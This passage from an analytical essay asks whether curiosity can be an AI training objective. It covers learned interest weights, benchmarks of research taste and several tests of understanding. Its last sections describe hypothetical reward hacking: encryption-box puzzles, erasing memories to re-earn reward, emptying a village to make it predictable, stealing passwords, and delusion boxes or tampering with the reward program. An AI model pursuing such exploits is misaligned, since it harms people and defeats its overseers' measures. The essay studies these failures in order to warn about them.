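and training adjusts the weights until the model predicts people's choices well. If 90 per cent of people prefer a question about the law to one about a grain of sand, the law question gets nine times the weight, which is more than enough for the law to win. The method has a quirk, though. If everybody prefers the law, the ratio has no upper limit, even if they all prefer it only slightly. It measures how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much they care.

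#### Language models as judges of interest

People can't rate every question a system might consider, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) addressed a problem with learning progress. After an agent discards the tasks it can't learn, countless learnable but dull ones remain, such as minor variations on tasks it has already mastered. Since interest is hard to define, they had a language model judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that it has absorbed people's sense of this from their writing.

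The successor system in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) writes its own tasks as code. Before adding a new task, it retrieves the most similar ones from its archive and uses a model to judge whether the new task is interesting by comparison, meaning novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. A model used this way can detect when ten questions are the same question in different words, which no formula in this section could do. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the approach works in practice, but they object that models have no special insight into what they could still learn. They allow that people and machines might eventually agree on what is interesting.

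*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict what people find interesting. In the study, 63 people with some college maths and 12 models rated the same competition problems from 0 to 100. Each model's average ratings explained between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the people explained 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as possible.

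The averages hide some differences between people and models. Ratings varied far more from person to person than they did across repeated answers from most of the models. Interest and difficulty were also less closely linked in people's ratings, where one explained about 47 per cent of the variation in the other, compared with 90 per cent or more for reasoning models. A curious system that took its weights from such a model would tend to treat hard questions as interesting. The test used only 18 problems and the models are now old, but a mix-up between interest and difficulty would be easy to miss because the average ratings look so good.

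#### Models choosing what to learn

Rating a problem is different from choosing what to work on. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, which has two or four ingredients in a fixed order. The game then shows whether the guess was right. Some recipes contain clues to others. The game ends with a test on all the potions, plus two new ones whose recipes a player could work out from the rest. Nobody had told the players about the test or paid them for learning recipes, so what they learned, they learned mostly for its own sake.

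People gradually worked out how to brew different potions and then practised them in rotation. They brewed correctly 40 per cent of the time while playing and 64 per cent of the time in the test on the familiar potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during play but much worse in the test. They tended to find an easy recipe and brew it repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, as did Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe and cycled through the potions as people did, but its 50 runs were much more alike than 50 people would be.

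Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act like a student taking part in the study, changed little. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison, and all five models are well behind the current ones, so the individual results may not last. A stronger objection is that these models were trained for years to get things right, but not to learn for its own sake. It is therefore unsurprising that they kept brewing the same potion, and this doesn't prove that they would misjudge which recipe is interesting if asked. The study is still a good reason not to use a model's own choice of goals in place of a person's. Molinaro and colleagues add that matching people isn't always desirable.

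#### Judging research

For a system meant to understand the universe, the relevant human judgement is probably that of researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this judgement for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

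Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals agreed only 53 per cent of the time. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. A majority vote would need about 40 such people to be right 95 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points and limited how often any proposal appeared. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77 per cent of the time.

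The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of these pairs. Almost all the others were indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points. Some failures occurred because the models favoured whichever proposal answered its prompt better, even though they were instructed not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent. In the discussion around *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web, so neither was at their best.

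Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41 per cent. A score below 50 per cent could be bad luck on a small test, or it could mean that the model has consistent preferences that differ from the researchers'. A system that used such preferences as its weights would work hard on what the researchers would have rejected.

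Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems in AI and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert on each task with less than half the experimental compute. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. It asked 19 models for research proposals, which graders compared blindly with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Nearly all the frontier models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on research design, but most lost on whether the question was worth answering.

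The objective's policy is sound, but its weights are not. Hall and Myers also found that their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They wonder whether people value a good research question partly because a person came up with it. If so, a model may have no stable target to learn, at least in that field.

Developers could look at what researchers actually do instead of asking anyone. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models' ideas matched the new papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. The models found the general directions fairly easily but missed the concrete approaches, which is nearly the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. The two tests measure different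 things, since a clever design that nobody tried counts as a miss in *IdeaTaste* but can win in Hall and Myers's test. Several of the models in *IdeaTaste* are also small and cheap.

When experts reviewed a sample of the proposals without knowing who wrote each one, the unmatched proposals did worst, which suggests that they were not good ideas that people had overlooked. Even so, weights that reward resemblance to published research would favor topics that were fashionable or well funded. *TastyBench* tried using the speed at which papers collect citations as a measure of good choices, but its creators suspect that the measure is flawed.

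### Is curiosity as hard to specify as values?

Some critics of Musk's plan argue that specifying human curiosity is the same problem as alignment. Most people would rather learn a friend's secret than the mass of the electron, and different people want to know about different friends. To build an AI with human curiosity, developers would have to reconcile everyone's interests, turn the result into a training objective and make sure that the trained system adopts it. Anyone who wants to give an AI human values would have to do the same with those values.

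The parallel is good, but it doesn't show that the two are equally hard. Disagreements about curiosity are easier to settle, because a research budget can fund work on both black holes and beetles, and one person's answer doesn't take away another's. Many disagreements about values concern a single outcome that everyone has to live with. Curiosity weights can also be quite wrong without doing damage. In the sand example, any weight for the sand below one half leads to the same decision. People also agree most where the differences are large. In *TASTE*, agreement about proposals from different prompts rose from 64 to 79 per cent when the comparison left out pairs with scores only 1 point apart.

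This tolerance for error shrinks as the system gets better at finding high scores. Suppose a learned model of human interest rates every kind of question correctly except for one in a million, which it overrates a thousandfold. A check on 1,000 random kinds of question would miss the mistake 99.9 per cent of the time. A policy that compares the rating of every kind of question with the effort needed to answer it would probably find the mistake and put its effort there. Researchers who train AI on learned models of human values face the same problem.

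The weights, however they are chosen, set only how much an answer is worth, and λ accounts for the money and computing an experiment uses. Neither accounts for whether the people in the experiment agreed to it. Somebody would have to add that separately, and it is a question of values in the ordinary sense.

So the critics' claim looks too strong for a system that suggests research and leaves the decision to people, because rough weights would be enough and people could correct them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI safety research, where models take over the tasks with measurable results and people still decide which measures are worth maximising, and why. The claim seems about right for a system that maximises the score on its own.

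## Measuring understanding

A sailor who memorised a port's tide table could predict the times of its high tides as well as an oceanographer could, without knowing that the Moon affects them. So even if people agreed on which questions to ask and how much weight to give each, rewarding a system for right answers might produce one that resembles the sailor rather than the oceanographer. A score that distinguished the two would have to measure what the sailor lacks, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

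### What the sailor lacks

Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), roughly, that people understand something better when they can derive more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. A port has about 700 high tides a year. American forecasters predict them by adding up 37 regular waves, so anyone who knows the size and timing of each wave can derive a century of tides from a page of numbers. On this view, a test of understanding would measure how short a system's model is and how much can be derived from it, which is close to what compression progress rewards. But forecasters fit the waves to past measurements in that port, and the numbers are little help in predicting how dredging the harbour would change the tides.

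Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding means grasping what depends on what. In his entry on understanding in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2021), he connects this grasp with an ability to work out how one thing would change if another did. We can therefore test understanding by asking what would happen if something were different. The oceanographer, unlike the sailor, can work out that if the Moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising pull would be an eighth as strong, because that pull falls with the cube of the distance.

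Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that understanding depends on skill in using a theory. In his sense, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without calculating exactly. An oceanographer, for example, sees at once that the tides must be largest at new and full moon, because the Sun and the Moon then pull along the same line. This test is hard to apply to a computer, which calculates every answer. The nearest equivalent may be to limit how much computation it can use.

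De Regt doesn't require the theory to be true. Galileo believed that the Earth's motion caused the tides by making the seas slosh about, and somebody could become very skilled at using that theory. Nagel (2023) argues in *Natural curiosity* that curiosity aims at knowledge, a mental state that can only attach to truths. On this view, Galileo didn't know why there are tides, however well he could explain them.

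Nagel thinks curious animals seek surprise because a brain can't directly compare its beliefs with the truth. Animals learn by correcting their prediction errors, so surprising situations tend to bring them knowledge. By surprise she means the violation of an expectation. White noise isn't surprising in this sense, although a predictor incurs a loss on every frame. She warns against confusing markers of knowledge with knowledge itself. Surprise is a useful marker for rats because of the kind of world they live in, and a reward for an AI is also only a marker.

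Nagel (2023) argues in *Knowledge and surprise* that artificial learners can have knowledge too. When an agent finishes learning by trial and error, its estimates of which actions bring reward stop changing because they are true. This suggests testing whether the learner would have dropped a belief if it had been false, as well as whether the belief is true.

A strict truth requirement, though, excludes too much. Newton's theory of gravity is false in detail, but it seems to have helped people understand the tides long before Einstein. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that models scientists know to be false, such as the ideal gas, can still provide understanding. To allow for this, a score based on truth would need someone to decide which errors matter.

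### Prediction loss

The most practical candidate is the loss that language models already minimise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to compare their models by log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text the models haven't seen. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of the result. He also argues that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, which resembles Wilkenfeld's account, although Pachocki is writing about intelligence and not about understanding.

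According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two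 years of ordinary research took effect at once.

Whatever caused the acceleration, a falling loss has been a good sign that models are getting better at hard intellectual work. The loss also takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't depend on a judge that a model could flatter, because it measures only how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

However, models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve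 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast over time as the best scores did.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If understanding is partly skill in using what one has learned, as de Regt thinks, then o3 may well have understood more than GPT-4o, and comparing their losses would not have shown it. OpenAI also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although working out the consequences of what one already knows is a large part of theoretical science.

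The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which is sensible for a software company but covers little of the universe. The sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this.

Even with better text, an average over tokens would hide most of what matters. Suppose that understanding a law of physics saves a model 10 bits on one token in a million, and that predicting commas slightly better saves it 0.01 bits on one token in ten. The improvement on commas then lowers the average loss 100 times as much as understanding the law does.

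### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Commas could in principle be given less weight. A more serious problem is that a model might predict a subject almost perfectly without finding the law behind it, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

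F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the planets' positions into tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet would stay where it was.

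To find out whether the network had learned Newton's physics, they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples, because the force is a simple function of them. In our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples:

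| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it copied the answer from the most similar cases. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times. They conclude that the network relied on a collection of rules of thumb.

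The formulas make the result look stranger than it is. A program that searches through sines and cosines will find some formula for any set of bad predictions, so the table is good evidence that the forces were wrong but weak evidence that the network had learned five theories of gravity. It is also impossible to work out the force on a light planet from its orbit alone, because the force depends on the planet's mass and the orbit hardly does. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying two true force values from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from their motions, but the search again returned a wrong law, m₁/e^r.

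In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the true force at 10 of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. The answers from o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly poor, although all three could have written out Newton's law on request. The result may not hold for today's much stronger models, but the experiment distinguishes knowing a law from recognising where it applies.

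### Why the loss can favour Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced some of the causes to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. As a result, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

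Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors. This improved the predictions, but the network still mainly fitted ellipses. To get Newton's physics, they had to shorten its memory. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

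and the acceleration depends only on the current position, so the last two positions are enough. Liu and colleagues compared networks that saw 2 positions with networks that saw 100. They checked how well a simple linear formula could read the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from a network's internal activity, with 1 meaning perfectly:

| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
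| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Predictions further ahead | Worse | Better |

The last row matters most for a curiosity reward. The network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that calculated forces, because estimates from a long stretch of orbit are less sensitive to noise than estimates from two points. A reward for prediction alone would therefore have favored the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

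Their remedy relies on hindsight, because they chose two positions knowing what Newton's laws look like. They present this choice as a general assumption that nature works locally, which is reasonable for much of physics. But a system studying an unknown subject wouldn't know how much of the past to ignore. They also acknowledge that reading a quantity from a network requires knowing what to look for.

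Even their Newtonian network would fail Grimm's test. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. The network would predict that the planet keeps circling, because it receives only positions and every sun in its training data had the same mass.

### Right answers and what they prove

An exam could test a model's understanding of gravity directly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Somebody who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. A machine that misunderstands the concept in ways no person does could answer those questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin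 understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When researchers asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The next table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. In the classification task, guessing would be right half the time, so the published failure rate is double the share of wrong answers.

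| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Requiring models to make several correct classifications as well as give the definition helped only modestly. Models that passed this stricter test still made many mistakes on further questions.

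Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for contradictions. They had each model write an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked the same model to classify it. About 11 per cent of the classifications contradicted what the model had been asked to write, for a published rate of 0.22. In another test, the models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the grades were wrong, for a published rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer.

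The second test's rate is a lower bound on errors, but some of those errors may be slips or the result of badly written questions. The two tests also give different results for individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never contradicted itself in the first, with a rate of 0.03, but had a rate of 0.66 in the second. Many people who can define a sonnet can't write a good one, so failing to apply a concept doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but human scores would be more convincing.

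The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on these rates. A high exam score is evidence of understanding only if the machine's possible misunderstandings resemble a student's, and a better score doesn't show that they do.

### New tasks, changed worlds and explanations

Another approach is to let a learner explore and then test it on a problem it wasn't told about. Nagel describes a 1988 experiment with two groups of rats, one raised in plain cages and the other among wooden toys, tunnels and metal enclosures. The researchers put each rat in an arena and chased it with a noisy remote-controlled car. The escape route lay under a box that the rats could enter only from the top. Only rats that had grown up with things to explore escaped within three minutes. Nobody had trained them for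 this task, so what they had learned must have been general enough to transfer.

Warrier and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for AI in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*. An agent first explores a small grid world without any reward. It then has to fill in missing frames, reach a goal or notice that the rules have changed. The 517 people who took the test did better than three leading models of the time. The design suits a pure-curiosity objective particularly well because the exploration has no purpose other than learning. However, the result is more than a year old, and the best models have improved a lot since then.

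The result of a transfer test can depend heavily on which new tasks the testers choose. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games of Othello, a board game played with black and white tiles. The networks saw only the list of moves, and their top guess for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained one of these networks to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. It seemed to have learned only as much about the board as it needed for its original training task.

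The researchers then tried two kinds of transfer with a transformer. In one, it had to identify which colour had more tiles. Training on the games first raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent, so it must have learned something useful about the board. In the other, they gave each board an arbitrary label, trained the network on 100 examples and checked whether it treated identical boards alike and distinguished different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, training on the games left the score for identical boards at about 0.70 and lowered the score for different boards from 0.84 to 0.62. Taken alone, each task would lead to the opposite conclusion from the other about whether the network understood the board.

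Questions about what would happen if something changed come closer to testing understanding as Grimm describes it. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (De Regt and three colleagues, 2024) proposes asking what is the case, why it is so and what would happen if things were different. But a language model may have read the answers to the usual questions of this kind. *NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters known laws of physics and has models discover the new versions by running simulated experiments. Models must answer with a formula, so the test also covers explanation. The best models of 2025 could often find simple laws, but they did much worse when the systems were complicated or the measurements noisy.

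Few explanations outside physics are single formulas. One way to score other kinds of explanation is to give them to a second learner and measure how much its predictions improve. The WorldLLM experiment did roughly this, but its hypotheses seem to have helped mainly by passing on the game's phrasing.

### What happens when a measure becomes the reward

All of these measures are useful evidence of understanding in a system that hasn't been trained on them. A student who can solve an unfamiliar problem probably understands the subject, because there are few other ways to solve it. Training on a measure favors anything that raises the score, including those other ways, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of understanding.

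Suppose a system can raise its score on a set of exam questions from 60 to 100 per cent either by understanding the subject, which takes 10,000 updates, or by memorising patterns in the questions, which takes 500. The gradient shows which small change improves the score right now, so the system will usually learn the patterns first. Once it answers every question correctly and confidently, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Understanding the subject would then bring no further reward, so training never pushes the system towards it.

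The shortcut depends on what the reward measures:

| What the system earns a reward for | How it could earn it without the rest |
|---|---|
| Low prediction loss | Fit the curves, as Kepler's ellipses do, without finding the law |
| Right answers | Learn definitions and typical examples |
| Success on new tasks | Practise every kind of task that the task-writing program can produce |
| Predicting the effects of changes | Learn how the simulator responds, including its errors |
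| Explanations that a judge accepts | Learn what the judge finds convincing |
| Explanations that help a second learner | Pass on answers instead of reasons |

Combining the measures makes it harder for the system to find shortcuts. If the reward is the lowest of the six scores instead of their average, the system can't make up for bad explanations with good predictions. But it can still use a separate shortcut for each measure, so high scores on all six may not show understanding.

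Developers could also keep one test out of the reward and use it only as a check, which would work for a while. If they train 100 systems and keep the one that does best on the hidden test, they select for whatever passes it, but only weakly, because a choice among 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits of information. A training run selects far more strongly. The hidden test therefore remains informative much longer than the rewarded ones, as long as the developers don't keep adjusting the training until the system passes.

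### Could understanding be nothing more than passing the tests?

Some people would say this makes understanding sound more mysterious than it is. They would argue that a system that predicts well, solves new problems, foresees the effects of changes and gives true explanations does everything an expert does. People judge one another's understanding by such abilities because they can't observe it directly. De Regt and his colleagues take this view in their benchmark proposal and define understanding by what a person or machine can do.

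The philosopher Ned Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation of a certain length would pass any test of that length, yet surely understand nothing. But no real computer could work this way. A physics problem with 300 yes-or-no conditions has about 10⁹⁰ versions, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that answers fresh, randomly chosen versions correctly can't have stored all the answers, so it must have compressed them into some regularity that generates them. Requiring compression is therefore enough to exclude Block's machine.

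The regularity might still be the wrong one, as the ellipses show. A network that fits them would pass any number of randomly chosen tests about undisturbed orbits, and only somebody who thought of disturbing the Sun would notice the problem. So the view that understanding is nothing more than passing every test is plausible only if the tests include ones that nobody has thought of yet. Block's machine fails those too, but a training process can't reward a system for passing them, because the score can only include tests that exist.

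Scientists face the same limitation with their theories, and they respond by inventing new tests. In 1964, almost fifty years after Einstein published general relativity, the physicist Irwin Shapiro realised that it implied a small delay in radar signals passing close to the Sun. Astronomers measured the delay a few years later. The measurement counts in the theory's favour largely because Einstein could not have fitted his theory to it.

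## What maximising the score would lead a system to do

A system that answers questions can exploit a curiosity score by finding shortcuts to the answers, and one that also acts can change what there is to learn. In 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which blogged the talk live, he extended the idea from science to art, saying that a good caricaturist discovers how to represent a famous face in a few lines. In the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed something that would score far higher than science or art.

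### The encryption box

Yudkowsky recalled the exchange in a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He had suggested building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts 1,000 ones with a random 128-bit key. The result looks random, so the system has to store it as 1,000 bits. Then the device displays the key. The system can now replace the stored stream with the key and a 40-bit instruction to encrypt 1,000 ones, which takes 168 bits in total. It also needs a program for the cipher, but only has to store that once. The description has shrunk by 832 bits, so the system earns 832. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

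In the sand example, the system scored about 495 bits of compression progress for discovering a law of nature, which it could do only once. With the device, it scores more than that in every round. Longer streams raise the score further, and with a million ones, each key adds about 999,800 bits. The system can't avoid the surprise by working out the key itself, because a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

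Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the general mistake. A designer considers several things the system might do, finds science scores highest among them, and concludes that the system will do science. But the system chooses from everything it can think of, and the designer probably never considered a plan as strange and worthless as the box. A system that can't yet build such a box may well do science, so its good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what it will do later.

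The box affects the candidate rewards differently:

| Reward | Bits per round |
|---|---|
| Learning progress on the encrypted stream | 1,000 |
| Compression progress | 832 |
| Information gain, if each key is a fact to learn | 128 |
| Information gain, if the keys are random draws | 0 |

Learning progress gives the highest score because it has no penalty for storing the key. Information gain assumes an ideal reasoner, which tries every key as soon as it sees the encrypted stream. This reasoner already knows the key when the device displays it, so its total gain from the round is the key's 128 bits. The next key adds another 128 bits.

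Whether a key is a fact or noise depends on how someone writes the hypotheses. The right screen's pattern was a fact, but if the screen drew a new pattern after every showing, it would be equivalent to the middle screen. The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues, which doesn't treat noise as information, would therefore leave the box once it had learned how the box worked. Practical systems don't have such a clear division between fact and noise. If the reward comes from a language model's beliefs before and after an observation, every new key changes an answer, much as reworded discoveries scored as surprising again in AutoDiscovery.

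### Repairing the score

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, analysed a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk. A program stretches a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that look random. A system with limited compute has to store all 2n bits until it reads the seed, and then needs to store only about n. Its score is the reduction of about n bits, so a longer seed gives a higher score.

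The reward for reading the seed depends on how the score counts computing time. If the score counts only the length of the description, the reward is zero, because a short program could already find a seed by trying each one until the output matched the beginning of the sequence. If the score also counts time, as the Speed Prior does, the description that uses this search comes to about n + log₂ n bits for an n-bit seed. Reading the seed reduces that to n, so the reward for a 1,000-bit seed is about 10 bits instead of 1,000.

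But a real system can't search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, and compression progress is meant for such limited systems. Looks therefore proposes weighting the data, so that a system is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not the output of a random-number program. This works if the weights are right, but it gives up the main attraction of compression progress, which was that nobody had to decide what is worth knowing.

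Another fix is to give no reward for solving puzzles the system has made itself. A simple version would exclude any observation that the system's actions caused, but that would also rule out experiments, since a chemist who mixes two compounds causes the result. A narrower rule could reward only learning about things that existed before the system acted. It would still allow most of astronomy, but not the study of a newly made material. It would also leave the system free to collect other people's secrets. The internet carries an enormous amount of encrypted data, and a system rewarded for each key has an incentive to steal passwords.

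MIRI calls this kind of failure the nearest unblocked strategy. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with the goal of making people smile proposes giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and the AI later finds a way to make people's brains produce their own opiates. Each patch appears to work until the system is capable enough to find the next-best plan, which tends to resemble the one the patch blocked.

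### Forgetting, and changing the answers

A system can also earn a reward twice for the same discovery by forgetting it in between. Suppose it deletes the short program for the alternating screen and later finds it again. If the training program tests the old and new models on the same 1,000 frames each time, the system loses 960 bits and then earns them back, so it gains nothing. But if the reward ignores losses, or counts any change as progress, each deletion lets the system earn more reward. The same happens if the system can also delete the frames, because the test can then no longer detect the loss. The training program therefore needs its own copy of the history, stored where the system can't access it.

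Information gain has the same weakness in one of its two forms. If the reward is the KL divergence caused by each look, an agent that looks at the particle screen ten times and erases its memory after each of the first nine looks earns 10 bits. If the reward is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, as Aslanides defines it, each erasure subtracts 1 bit and the total is 1 bit. The entropy version can give an agent a negative reward for valid evidence, but it is safer for an agent that can edit its own memory.

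The complete objective with question weights doesn't reward forgetting, but it can reward a system for changing the world to make it easier to predict. Suppose one question is how many people will live in a certain village in ten years, and the system thinks every number from 0 to 1,023 is equally likely. Careful study might narrow this to 64 equally likely numbers, which is worth 4 bits. Emptying the village would make the answer zero, which is worth the full 10 bits.

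Developers could prevent this by asking only about facts that the system can't influence, such as the results of past experiments. They could also ask what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but nobody can observe that outcome to score the answer.

### Self-deception

The box and the village both involve changing the world, but a system may find it easier to change its own inputs. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The agent can program it to replace any observation before it arrives. The paper considers four idealised agents, each with unlimited compute.

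An agent that maximises an outside reward programs the box to always show the maximum reward. If it can earn half the maximum without the box, it switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations makes the box show that the agent has reached the goal. An agent that tries to predict its inputs makes them predictable, and so stops observing the world.

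The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently. Its objective is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and the output of a program it wrote itself can't rule out anything about the outside world. Ring and Orseau, who were looking for ways in which agents cheat, conclude that this type of agent may be the most suitable for an artificial general intelligence. Their result is one of the better arguments for a pure-curiosity objective.

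The argument has two important limits, because real systems differ from the ideal agent. The ideal agent instantly knows everything its own program will output. A real system doesn't, so it could program the delusion box to run the encryption device and have an endless supply of puzzles without looking at the world. The ideal agent also values knowledge directly, whereas a real system's gradient updates depend on a number that a program computes. A system that learned to pursue that number would resemble the first of the four agents and would have a reason to tamper with the program.

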